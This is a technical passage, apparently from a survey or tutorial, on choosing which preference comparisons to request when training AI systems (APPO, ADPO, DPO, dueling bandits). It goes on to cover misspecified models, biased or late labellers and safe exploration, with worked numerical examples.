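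| Substitute | The agent asks when | Extra computation | What happens to the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | several networks disagree | one training run per network | lost, because the true function may lie outside the ensemble |
| Gradient features | earlier queries say little about this pair | a very large matrix, or an approximation of it | survives in theory for very wide networks |
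| Prediction margin | the network predicts a small difference in value | almost none | lost, because a network can be confident and wrong |

### APPO: a threshold on uncertainty

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, begin with a case in which uncertainty is easy to calculate. They assume that the value of an action is a weighted sum of $d$ known features $\psi(x,a)$ with unknown weights. Write $v=\psi(x,a)-\psi(x,b)$ for the difference between the features of two actions. The uncertainty about the pair is

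$$u_t(a,b)=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}v},\qquad \Sigma_t=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{earlier queries }s}v_sv_s^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. Suppose there are two features and $\lambda=1$, and the labeller has judged three pairs that differ by 1 in the first feature only. The uncertainty about another such pair is then 0.5, while a pair that differs by 1 in the second feature still has an uncertainty of 1.

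Their algorithm, APPO (Active Proximal Policy Optimization), does the following in each round:

1. It estimates the weights from the answers so far.
2. It draws a baseline action $b$, with equal probability for every action.
3. It computes an optimistic lead over $b$ for every action, which is the estimated lead plus $\rho\,u_t$. The multiplier $\rho$ is large enough that, with high probability, the optimistic lead is never below the true one. APPO picks the action $a$ with the largest optimistic lead.
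4. If $u_t(a,b)$ is at most a threshold $\Gamma$, it plays the pair without asking and changes nothing.
5. Otherwise it draws a new first action from its current policy, asks the labeller to compare it with $b$, and raises the probability of actions with a large optimistic lead.

Skipping the question in step 4 is safe if $2\rho\Gamma<\Delta$. The optimistic lead of $a$ is at least that of the best action $a^*$, which is at least the true lead of $a^*$. The optimistic lead of $a$ also exceeds its true lead by at most $2\rho\Gamma$. So the true lead of $a$ is below that of $a^*$ by less than the gap $\Delta$, which is possible only if $a$ is itself a best action.

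The number of queries is limited because each one adds to $\Sigma_t$. A query about a pair with uncertainty $u$ multiplies the determinant of $\Sigma_t$ by $1+u^2$. If every query exceeds the threshold, the determinant grows at least as fast as $(1+\Gamma^2)^n$ after $n$ queries, but with bounded features it cannot grow faster than roughly $n^d$. So $n$ is at most of the order of $d/\Gamma^2$, up to logarithms. Since $\rho$ grows as $\sqrt d$, the threshold has to be of the order of $\Delta/\sqrt d$, and the result is

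$$\text{Regret}_T=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\Delta}\right),\qquad\text{Queries}_T=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}\right).$$

As printed, APPO tests one pair and then queries another, because it redraws the first action after the test. The determinant argument does not cover a query whose uncertainty is below $\Gamma$.

APPO's query bound does not depend on the number of actions, whereas AURORA's contains $K^3$. This is an advantage when there are many possible actions, but the two results are not directly comparable. APPO needs to know the gap to set its threshold, and Ji and colleagues suggest finding it by trial and error. They also count only the regret of the first action. The second action is drawn at random even in rounds without a query, so with replies worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 it would keep losing an average of 0.37 per round. A designer can avoid this by sending only the first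 action whenever the agent does not ask for a comparison.

The short form of the bound also leaves out the effect of saturation. The multiplier $\rho$ is proportional to $\kappa$, so the number of queries grows as $\kappa^2d^2/\Delta^2$. The constants, like AURORA's, are unhelpful for budgeting. With ten features, a gap of 0.4, values that differ by at most 1 and a 5% risk of failure, the formulas in the appendix allow about 3 billion queries, a figure calculated here that does not appear in the paper.

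### Neural-ADB: features from the network itself

Neural-ADB, from *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, keeps APPO's measure of uncertainty but does not need known features. Instead, it gets an action's features from the gradient of a network, which measures how much the output for that action would change if each weight changed slightly. If the gradients for two actions differ in a direction that no earlier query covered, comparing the two could provide new information for training the network.

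The network estimates the hidden value of each action and trains on the logistic loss, with a penalty for weights that move far from their starting point. In each round, Neural-ADB searches a pool of contexts for the one that contains the most uncertain pair of actions. There it first picks the action with the highest predicted value. It then picks, from the other actions, the one with the highest total of predicted value and a bonus for uncertainty about how its value differs from the first's. A variant picks the second action by Thompson sampling. It draws a random score for each of the other actions, centred on the predicted difference in value from the first and with a spread proportional to the uncertainty, and picks the action with the highest score. The labeller then compares the two actions, and the network trains again on all the answers.

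Choosing the context suits a company with a store of prompts, but not an assistant that has to reply to whichever message arrives. Neural-ADB also requests a comparison label in every round, so it selects what to label but not when to stop. It guarantees a worst-case shortfall of the order of $\sqrt{\tilde d/T}$, where the effective dimension $\tilde d$ is the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix summed over all pairs of actions in all the chosen contexts. Because $\tilde d$ can grow with $T$, the bound is useful only if $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $T$.

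The practical difficulty is the size of the matrix $\Sigma_t$. A network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units has 12,100 weights, so $\Sigma_t$ has about 146 million entries. For a language model with 7 billion weights, it would have about $5\times10^{19}$. A designer could use only the last layer's gradients, or compress the gradients, but the proof does not cover either approach. The paper's tests use synthetic preference data.

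### Treating a whole response as one action

Tuning a language model can be treated as a contextual bandit problem, with the prompt as the context and the complete response as a single action. The model writes the response token by token (a token is a word or part of one), but the labeller judges only the finished text, and the next training prompt doesn't depend on that text. The horizon is therefore one, however long the response is. In a real conversation, the response affects the user's next message, so a designer who treats each turn as a separate bandit round has to ask labellers to take later turns into account.

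Each possible response is an action, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. No agent can compute a candidate set over all of them, so in practice the model generates a few responses to each prompt, and the agent chooses which of these to compare.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and co-workers introduced in 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate model of the hidden values. It starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model trained on demonstrations. The aim is a policy with a high average value that stays close to the reference, so the objective subtracts a penalty of strength $\tau$ for moving away (the usual symbol is β). The policy that maximises this objective is

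$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\tau},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the value gives

$$r(x,a)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}+\tau\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one value from another. Comparisons cannot reveal that constant, and DPO doesn't need it. If the labeller prefers $a^+$ to $a^-$, the margin and the loss are

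$$m=\tau\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid x)},\qquad \ell_{\text{DPO}}=\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right).$$

This is the logistic loss from the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, with the margin as the predicted difference in value.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives the good reply a probability of 20% and the poor reply 40%, and training changes both to 30%. With $\tau=0.1$ the margin is 0.07, so the model predicts that the labeller will prefer the good reply 51.7% of the time. The margin depends on how training changed the probabilities, not on which reply is now more likely.

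### ADPO: letting the model label the clear cases

ADPO (Active Direct Preference Optimization) is the practical version of APPO. It takes a batch of prompts with two responses each and computes the margin for every pair. If the margin is smaller than a threshold in either direction, it asks the labeller. If the margin is larger, it uses the model's own prediction as the answer, which is called a pseudo-label. It then takes one training step on the DPO loss for the whole batch. (The 2024 version prints the inequality in this rule the wrong way round, and the journal version corrects it.)

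The margin adds little computation because DPO already calculates it, but it measures uncertainty poorly. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and ADPO requests a label for every pair. Later, a small margin can mean that the model has not learned about the pair or that the two responses are equally good. In the second case, ADPO keeps requesting paid labels that hardly matter. When the margin is large but favours the wrong response, ADPO does not request a label, and the pseudo-label reinforces the mistake. Ji and colleagues state that APPO's theory does not apply to ADPO.

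They tested ADPO on a version of Mistral-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, that had already been trained on example conversations. The dataset contained about 62,000 prompts, each with two responses and a stored preference label, so a "query" during training meant looking up that label instead of asking a labeller. The table gives average scores on six standard tests, including TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

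| Method | Labels used | All six tests | TruthfulQA | Other five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 60.68 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 62.04 |
| DPO, full dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 62.01 |
| Active queries, no pseudo-labels | 38,000 | 58.46 | 41.39 | 61.87 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 61.70 |

ADPO had the highest average with about half the labels, but only because of TruthfulQA. On the other five tests together, it did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. The second and fourth rows are a better test of active querying. DPO stopped after 35,700 labels did at least as well as active selection with 38,000 labels and no pseudo-labels, so choosing which pairs to label had no visible benefit here. ADPO needed fewer labels because it trained on its own predictions and because the second half of the dataset helped no method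 much.

Relying more on pseudo-labels also lowered the score on GSM8k, a test of school arithmetic. With a lower threshold and 16,000 queries, the TruthfulQA score rose to 48.41, but the GSM8k score fell to 20.39, below the 27.90 the model scored before any preference training.

In the journal version, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained all the model's weights instead of a small added set, and the results look stronger. On a Mistral-based model, ADPO averaged 65.88 with 16,000 queries, against 62.80 for DPO with 62,000. On a model based on Google's Gemma, ADPO averaged 67.24 with 3,652 queries, against 64.67 for DPO with 6,751. But these averages cover only the three tests on which ADPO had led in 2024. When GPT-4 judged open-ended answers, ADPO scored slightly lower than DPO on the Mistral-based model (7.20 against 7.41 out of 10) and higher on the Gemma-based one (6.51 against 5.72).

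The journal version also reports that ADPO had assigned 43,904 pseudo-labels by the end of training on the Mistral-based model, and that 76.3% of them agreed with the stored labels. ADPO assigned a pseudo-label only when the margin was at least 1.3, where the DPO model gives its predicted winner a probability of at least 78.6%. The model was therefore somewhat overconfident on the pairs for which ADPO did not request a label.

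### Does choosing the pairs help?

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of active selection. It compared active with random selection of response pairs, using the same number of labels for each. The experiments used online DPO, in which the current policy generates new responses throughout training and a judge labels some of the pairs. They covered four language models with between 1.7 and 7 billion weights, and judges ranging from a small, weak reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5. The prompts tested harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following.

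Active selection gave no consistent advantage over random selection. With a strong open reward model as the judge, policies trained with either method won about 50–60% of comparisons against the starting model, with no significant difference between them. When GPT-5 was the judge, random selection also remained competitive. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long with the active method. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current policy are already informative, so the model learns nearly as much from a random sample of them as from an actively selected one.

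The active method did help in one fragile case. Training Gemma-2B to be harmless with the weak judge reduced average accuracy on general tests by 12.35 points under random selection, compared with 0.39 points under active selection. Only some of the random-selection runs collapsed, so the standard deviation across them was 14.08 points. The advantage was much smaller for the other models, and active selection never raised the win rate by a meaningful amount.

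The study tested only one selection rule, which is nearly the reverse of ADPO's. It picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the *largest* margins. If the model's predictions are right, then under the logistic link an answer about a pair with a margin of 3 gives less than a fifth as much information as one about a pair with a margin of 0. Asking about large margins helps only if the model is often confidently wrong. The result is so only weak evidence against asking about small margins, though the early-stopping comparison in the 2024 ADPO paper is also evidence against it.

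*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* argues on theoretical grounds against sampling prompts uniformly when the budget for labels is small, because the shortfall in the worst context may then never shrink. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 concerns a rare medicine, and nothing the model learns from other prompts applies to it. A random sample of 1,000 prompts will include no such prompts about 90% of the time. The policy may then handle them badly, but its average win rate would hardly change. Random selection can therefore match active selection in experiments that report averages and still fail in rare contexts. Designers who care about these contexts should sample them deliberately and test them separately.

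### Batches of trajectories

Paid labellers usually work in parallel and cannot wait for a model to retrain after every answer. The batch method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues addresses this for multi-step tasks. It assumes rewards are linear in known features and measures information with the same kind of matrix as APPO, built from differences between whole trajectories.

The agent first collects pairs of trajectories without asking labellers about them. It stops when the determinant of the matrix, calculated as if labellers had judged every pair once, has grown by a chosen factor. It then selects queries one at a time, always taking the pair that increases the determinant most, until the selected queries reach the same determinant. There are few batches because the determinant has to grow by a fixed factor in each one. With ten features, a million rounds, a doubling rule and trajectory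 features of length at most 1, the formula gives a limit of about 166 batches.

The saving comes from pairs whose two members are nearly alike. Suppose a batch has 22 pairs and two features. One pair differs by 1 in the first feature only, and another by 1 in the second only. Of the other 20, ten differ by 0.1 in the first feature only and ten by 0.1 in the second only. Starting from the identity matrix, asking about all 22 pairs gives a determinant of 4.41. The greedy rule asks about the two pairs with large differences and then about one of them again, which gives a determinant of 6 after three queries. The repeated question should go to a different labeller.

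Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright, using the true reward to generate the answers. They ran the experiment ten times, each with 30 rounds of feedback and 150-step trajectories. The policy performed about as well as one trained directly on the reward. Choosing the pairs by experimental design gave the best performance with far fewer queries than asking about every pair, though they report the savings only as a curve. The task is simple and the answers fit the assumed model exactly, so the test shows that the method works as designed but not how people's answers would affect it.

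Human supervisors of robots and cars also provide comparisons. When a supervisor takes over, their action is a better choice in that state than the agent's, and a DPO-style loss can use the pair. But the agent cannot choose which comparisons it gets. The supervisor may also intervene because they do not trust what the agent would do next, in which case the comparison partly reflects the agent's expected later behaviour instead of the single action. If the supervisor does not intervene, we learn only that the agent's action was tolerable.

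### A procedure

The steps below combine these results. The numbers are illustrative and a designer should adapt them.

1. Train an initial policy on demonstrations and sample several responses or actions in each context. If none of the samples is ever good, collect more demonstrations first.

2. Run a pilot in which two labellers independently judge the same 300 pairs. If each picks the better action with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Agreement of 68% therefore implies that $p$ is about 80%, if all pairs are equally difficult. The sampling error of the agreement rate is about 2.7 percentage points.

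3. Set the threshold so that the agent asks whenever the model's prediction is less reliable than a single labeller. For a labeller who is right 80% of the time, that is a margin of 1.39. Check on pilot pairs that were not used for training whether predictions of 80% come true about 80% of the time, and raise the threshold if they do not. Send a random tenth of the skipped pairs to labellers anyway. Without this check, nobody will notice confident mistakes.

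4. Let the batches grow. Retraining whenever the number of answers has increased by half takes the project from 500 answers to more than 10,000 in eight batches. Early batches are small because the model changes quickly and its choice of questions soon goes out of date.

5. Spend part of the early budget on random queries, with the same contexts, candidate actions and number of labels. If the active method uses pseudo-labels, the random one should too, since otherwise the test cannot separate the two effects. Repeat both with several random seeds. If active selection has no clear advantage after a few thousand labels, switch to random queries and merge the two sets of answers.

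6. Keep a set of contexts for evaluation only, and have people who did not label the training data compare the new policy's actions with the old one's without knowing which is which. A thousand comparisons measure a win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Run tests of general ability as well. With the weak judge, Oh and colleagues saw win rates above 90% in policies that had lost more than 10 points of accuracy.

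If the project trains a separate reward model, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a useful test. The reward model picks the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, and two other reward models score its choices. The new method's improvement over a baseline is then divided by the baseline's improvement over a random pick. If a random pick scores 0.50, the baseline 0.60 and the new method 0.62, the result is 20%.

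7. Decide before training what gain would justify another batch. None of these neural methods can prove, as AURORA does, that only one candidate remains, so the stopping rule has to rely on held-out comparisons. With a minimum gain of 3 points and about 1,070 fresh comparisons per batch, a real gain of exactly that size would fail to show up about half the time. Stopping only after two batches in a row without a detectable gain reduces that risk to about a quarter.

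## Detecting answers that mislead the learner

AURORA's guarantee assumes that the true preference function is in the class. If it isn't, the agent can rule out every function that ranks the best action first, stop asking, and play a worse action for the rest of the run.

### Stopping on the wrong action

Suppose the class contains only two functions, E and F, and neither is right. This could happen if the designer described replies only by length and tone, and neither feature explains why the good reply is better. The table uses the linear link and invented values, and its last column gives the average squared loss on comparisons between the good reply and the middling one.

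| | Good | Middling | Good minus middling | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.210 |
| E | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.300 |
| F | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.273 |

E ranks the good reply first but greatly overstates its lead. F ranks the middling reply first, but its predicted difference is closer to the true one, so it fits the answers better. The oracle's predictions therefore move towards F's, and each further comparison of the two replies adds $1.1^2=1.21$ to E's squared distance. Once that distance passes the threshold, the middling reply is the only candidate left. The agent then sends it without asking and loses 0.8 per round with both replies counted, or about 800,000 over a million rounds. The designer sees only that the agent has stopped asking, which also happens in a successful run.

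The problem is older than preference-based learning. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) points out that if no function in the class fits the data perfectly, some early active learners may never find the best one, even with unlimited labels.

More recently, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who answer moral questions by comparing two cases, and tested whether choosing the questions actively works better than choosing them at random. In one test, the learner's model class was wrong: it fitted a linear model, while the simulated person used a small decision tree. When the mismatch was large, active queries did about as well as random ones. Active queries could do worse than random ones when preferences changed drastically and each case had many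 features, because the learner chose its questions based on outdated answers. Active queries kept their advantage when the only problem was that people hesitated between cases of similar value.

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) reports a similar result for a simpler task, fitting a straight line to data from a cubic curve. Choosing points mainly for how informative they seemed gave worse predictions than choosing them at random. Giving more weight to how well the points represented the whole range restored good performance.

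One possible fix is to discard functions more cautiously. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) keeps a larger set of functions so that the best approximation in the class survives, but its guarantee holds only if the approximation error is no larger than the accuracy the designer wants. The guarantee would be of little use here, because F predicts that the good reply wins 45% of the time when the true figure is 70%, and E is off by 30 percentage points.

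### Audit queries

An audit query is a comparison that the agent requests at random, whether or not it is uncertain. For example, in 1% of the rounds in which it would not otherwise ask, the agent could request a comparison between the reply it would have sent and a randomly chosen alternative.

In the example, half of these audits compare the middling reply with the good one. After 36 such comparisons, the expected share of wins for the good reply is three standard errors above F's prediction. That takes about 72 audits, or 7,200 rounds, during which the agent loses about 5,800. Without audits it would have lost 800,000.

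Audits also add regret when the agent is right. If it sends the good reply, an audit pairs that reply with the middling or the poor one and loses 0.55 on average. Over a million rounds, 10,000 audits add about 5,500 to the regret. If a paid labeller answers the audits and users never see the alternatives, the only remaining cost is paying for the answers. But auditing a fixed share of rounds makes the number of queries grow in proportion to the length of the run, so AURORA's bound on queries no longer holds.

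The designer could let the share of rounds the agent audits fall over time. Auditing round $t$ with probability $1/\sqrt t$ takes about 2,000 audits in a million rounds. But by the end the agent audits only one round in a thousand, so it will be slow to detect a change in preferences.

The agent can also train on audit answers if it weights them correctly. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 messages are difficult, and the agent asks about all of them but audits only 10% of the 9,000 easy ones. It then has 1,000 answers about difficult messages and 900 about easy ones, so the difficult messages have over half the influence despite being a tenth of the traffic. Beygelzimer and colleagues correct this by weighting each answer by $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability with which the agent asked for it, so the 900 answers count as 9,000.

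They prove that if $p$ never falls below a fixed minimum $p_{\min}$, the weighted loss of every function in a finite class approaches its true average loss. The learner therefore eventually finds the function with the lowest loss. In the worst case, this takes $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, or 200 times as many if $p_{\min}$ is 10%.

This theorem would not help the agent in the example, because F does have the lower loss. Weighting prevents the choice of questions from distorting the fit, but the designer still has to notice the mismatch between the audit answers and the model's predictions, and then use a broader class.

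### When no best action exists

Suppose the labeller prefers reply a to b, b to c and c to a, each 60% of the time. Whichever reply the agent chooses, the labeller usually prefers another. These preferences break the transitivity assumption, so no set of hidden values can produce them. If the agent asks about all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting values are equal, so the fitted model doesn't show the cycle. If it compares only a with b, it will settle on a, even though the labeller usually prefers c to a.

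Such cases are not just a curiosity. Dudík and colleagues cite evidence that problems without an action that beats all others arise regularly in practice. Their solution, the von Neumann winner, is a set of probabilities $w$ such that for every action $b$,

$$\sum_a w(a)\,f^*(x,a,b)\ge 0.$$

An action drawn from $w$ is then at least as good on average as any fixed rival. Under the linear link, a 60% preference corresponds to a difference of 0.2. For the three replies, the condition therefore gives one inequality per rival:

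- Against a, reply c gains 0.2 and b loses 0.2, so $w(c)\ge w(b)$.
- Against b, reply a gains and c loses, so $w(a)\ge w(c)$.
- Against c, reply b gains and a loses, so $w(b)\ge w(a)$.

All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the agent should send each reply a third of the time. Any rival then wins exactly half of its comparisons, because it is equally likely to face itself, a reply it beats 60% of the time, or a reply it beats 40% of the time.

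The probabilities can be unequal. If c beats a 90% of the time and the other two preferences stay at 60%, the same calculation gives 1/6 for a, 2/3 for b and 1/6 for c. Reply b becomes the most common because it loses only narrowly to a and beats c, which beats a by a wide margin.

Dudík and colleagues show that a von Neumann winner is the same as an optimal strategy in a two-player game where each player picks an action and the preferences determine the score. A von Neumann winner therefore always exists, by the minimax theorem.

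One way to find the von Neumann winner is to have two learners play against each other. Busa-Fekete and colleagues' survey describes a method in which two copies of a bandit algorithm each propose an action and the labeller compares the two actions. One copy receives the result as its reward, and the other receives the same result with the opposite sign. MinMaxDB also allows cyclic preferences. Saha and Krishnamurthy show that with a single context, its regret bound limits the regret against any fixed mixture of actions, including the von Neumann winner.

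*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) lets the preferences change arbitrarily from round to round. It measures regret against the Borda winner, the action with the highest average win rate against the others, and proves that the best possible regret over $T$ rounds with $K$ actions is of the order of $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. But low Borda regret doesn't protect an agent against cycles. In the 60% cycle, all three replies have an average win rate of 50%, so always sending reply a incurs no Borda regret even though c beats it.

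More recent work has returned to mixtures. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) aims for a regularised von Neumann winner, in which a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy.

AURORA, GINOP, SI-CDB and ordinary DPO all rely on transitive preferences. A designer who switches to MinMaxDB gives up AURORA's stopping rule.

### Several imperfect labellers

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, analyse persistent errors by several labellers, who may be people or automated judges. In each of $T$ episodes, $M$ labellers compare the agent's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Let $p_t^*$ be the probability that an ideal labeller would prefer the agent's trajectory, and $p_t^m$ the probability that labeller $m$ does. The deviation budget $\omega$ limits how far each labeller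 may stray in total:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big|p_t^m-p_t^*\big|\le\omega\qquad\text{for every }m.$$

For linear rewards with $d$ features and known environment dynamics, their algorithm has regret at most of order $d\sqrt{T/M}+d\omega$. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\max\{\sqrt{T/M},\omega\}$. More labellers therefore reduce the harm from random noise but not the worst-case harm from bias.

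The algorithm gives each answer a weight of at most 1. It lowers the weight when plausible reward functions differ much more on the new pair than on earlier ones. A biased answer does the most damage on such pairs, because little earlier evidence contradicts it. A learner that treats all answers as unbiased can have regret of order $\omega\sqrt T$. The next table compares the formulas for a million episodes, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of features.

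| Labellers | Deviation budget | Weighted answers | Bias ignored, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 510 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 110 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000,000 |

A budget of 1,000 allows an average deviation of only 0.1 percentage points per answer. If the average deviation stays constant as the run gets longer, $\omega$ grows in proportion to $T$, and no algorithm can guarantee that average regret per episode shrinks to zero.

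The advantage of having many labellers mostly disappears if the agent must also learn how the environment behaves, because the bound then has another term of order $\sqrt{H^2d_P^3T}$, where $d_P$ is the number of features that describe the dynamics. With ten steps and ten such features, this term is about 316,000 in the table's setting, regardless of the number of labellers. The algorithm also needs an upper limit on $\omega$. Shi and colleagues suggest $\sqrt{T/M}$, but the guarantee fails if the true deviation is larger. The paper contains no experiments.

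Earlier work on dueling bandits measures corruption, the total amount by which an adversary alters the answers. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) assumes that one action beats all others and proves that average regret still shrinks to zero if total corruption grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) proves lower bounds on regret of order $d\sqrt T$ and $dC$, where $d$ is the number of features, $T$ the number of rounds and $C$ the number of corrupted answers. With 100,000 rounds, the second bound is larger once more than about 316 answers, or 0.3% of the total, are corrupted. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) gives an upper bound that also separates the loss due to uncertain decisions from the loss due to wrong feedback.

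These results describe the worst case, and many errors do far less harm. Suppose a labeller guesses 20% of the time and otherwise prefers the good reply to the middling one with probability 70%. The good reply wins 66% of comparisons instead of 70%. Over a million answers the deviations add up to 40,000, but the agent needs only about 56% more answers to identify the good reply. Errors are much more dangerous when they consistently favour one kind of action.

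### What no algorithm can recover

The proof of Shi and colleagues' lower bound shows why biased labellers limit how well any strategy can do. It uses two possible worlds. In one, the first action is better than the reference by a margin $\Delta$ in win probability, and in the other, the second action is. Every labeller answers by tossing a fair coin in both worlds, so no analysis of the answers can show which world the agent is in. If the worlds are equally likely, any strategy picks the worse action half the time on average, for an average loss of $\Delta T/2$ over $T$ episodes. The labellers' answer probabilities differ from an ideal labeller's only when the agent picks the better action, and then by $\Delta$, so each labeller's total deviation is also $\Delta T/2$ on average.

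A shared bias can be harder to notice than random answers. Suppose every labeller overvalues long replies by 0.5, and only the middling reply is long. They then answer as if the good reply were worth 0.9, the middling one 1.0 instead of 0.5, and the poor one 0.2. Their answers are transitive, they agree with each other as often as unbiased labellers would, and the model predicts their answers well. Audit queries don't reveal the bias either, because the same labellers answer them.

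The designer needs evidence from outside the comparisons to detect such an error. For the assistant, this could be whether the user's problem was solved, or a sample of replies that specialists have checked for accuracy. Another group of labellers helps only if its members do not share the bias.

### Late answers

Labellers may take hours to answer, and some never do. In *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let the agent continue while it waits, and it discards any answer that takes longer than $W$ rounds. They assume each answer arrives in time with the same known probability $q$.

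Their method records a 1 if the first action wins and the answer arrives in time, and a 0 otherwise, then divides the record by $q$. Suppose the first action is the good reply, which wins 70% of the time, and 80% of answers arrive in time. The average record is 0.56, and dividing by $q = 0.8$ recovers 0.70. The method uses these corrected records in the logistic loss.

For linear values with $d$ features, the regret bound is on the order of $\kappa Wd\sqrt T/q$, where $\kappa$ is the usual measure of saturation, $W$ is the length of the waiting window in rounds, and $q$ is the share of answers that arrive within it. A longer window increases both $W$ and $q$. If extending it from 10 to 20 rounds raises $q$ from 80% to 95%, the factor $W/q$ rises from 12.5 to about 21, so the bound gets worse even though more answers arrive.

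Wang and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with 20 actions and 20 features, and on 29 tasks in which the agent chose among 500 prompts for a language model. The method had lower regret than both an agent that trained only on the answers received so far and one that filled in missing answers with its own predictions. The second result is unsurprising because an agent that trains on its own predictions can reinforce its mistakes.

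The first result is more surprising, because if lateness is unrelated to the answer, the answers that arrive are a random sample and leaving out the rest causes no bias. For the pair above, dividing by $q$ gives an estimate with about 47% more variance than averaging the answers received. The advantage in the experiments may therefore depend on details of the algorithms.

If lateness does depend on the answer, neither approach is safe. For example, users may answer quickly when the first reply is bad and not answer at all when it is good. A designer should check whether early and late answers differ, and follow up on a random sample of the missing ones.

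### Harm while the agent explores

Even when answers are accurate, the agent may have to show people bad actions to get them. *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, from October 2026, requires the agent to perform nearly as well as a trusted baseline policy throughout the run. An action's score is its probability of beating the best available action, so the best action scores 0.5. In every round, the scores of the better action in each pair so far must add up to at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's total.

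Suppose the baseline always sends the middling reply and $\alpha$ is 5%. Under the logistic link, the good, middling and poor replies score 0.500, 0.401 and 0.332, and the agent must average at least 0.381. A round that shows the good reply beside any other scores 0.119 above that minimum, and a round that pairs the poor reply with itself scores 0.049 below it. One round of the first kind therefore offsets two of the second.

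The agent doesn't know these scores, so MaxInP-BC, the algorithm for linear values, calculates a cautious lower limit for each proposed pair. It shows the pair only if the accumulated surplus stays at or above zero. Otherwise it pairs the baseline's action with the action that would make the comparison most informative. This is safe because only the better item counts. Showing the baseline's action twice would also be safe, but the answer would provide no information.

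Conservative methods for ordinary bandits test a lower limit on total reward. Using the same test with preference comparisons can make regret grow in proportion to $T$, because the absolute level of the values can't be learned from comparisons. MaxInP-BC avoids this by using only differences between values. With high probability, it satisfies the constraint in every round, and the constraint adds a term to the regret bound that does not grow with $T$. This term is proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, so halving the permitted shortfall quadruples it.

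The experiments used synthetic data, 10,000 rounds and 50 runs per setting. The safety ratio is the agent's total score divided by the baseline's.

| | Required ratio | Lowest ratio, unconstrained | Lowest ratio, constrained | Regret relative to unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear values | 0.95 | 0.839 | 0.991 | 1.39 times |
| General values | 0.98 | 0.862 | at least 1.014 | 2.69 times |

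The unconstrained methods fell short for roughly the first 100 and 190 rounds. However, the experiments used tuned parameters that the theorems do not cover, and the ratios are averages over runs. The constraint is also lenient, because it allows a user to see a very bad reply beside an acceptable one. That is tolerable on a page of search results, but not for an agent that carries out one of the two actions at random. The guarantee also assumes the correct class of value functions, so an agent with a class like E and F could violate the constraint while its calculations show a surplus.

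### Signs to watch

A designer can test for order effects by repeating a sample of pairs with the two actions swapped. If order has no effect and 400 pairs are each shown in both orders, the action shown first should win about half of the 800 answers. If it wins 54%, that is more than two standard errors above half, and the labellers probably favour whichever action comes first. If labellers each answer consistently but disagree with one another, the cause is something else, such as different preferences or readings of the question.

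The direction of preference cycles is much more informative than their number, because noise alone produces many cycles. If three actions are equally good, one answer per pair gives a cycle 25% of the time. If the preferences really are cyclic, with each action preferred to the next 60% of the time, this rises only to 28%. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, both directions are equally likely whatever the hidden values, because the differences in value cancel around the cycle. With the 60% preferences, 77% of the cycles run in the same direction. After comparing all three pairs 100 times, the designer would expect about 22 cycles one way and 6 the other.

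The designer should check calibration on audit answers that the agent has not trained on, and report results separately for each kind of context and for pairs the agent no longer asks about. To get a reference point for the rate of asking, the designer can simulate answers from the fitted model and run the same algorithm on them many times. If the real agent stopped asking much earlier than the simulated ones, it may have ruled out functions on weak evidence.

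| Sign | Likely causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The action shown first wins too often | Order bias | Randomise the order and include it in the model |
| Labellers contradict each other but not themselves | Different preferences or readings of the question | Clarify the question, then fit a model for each group |
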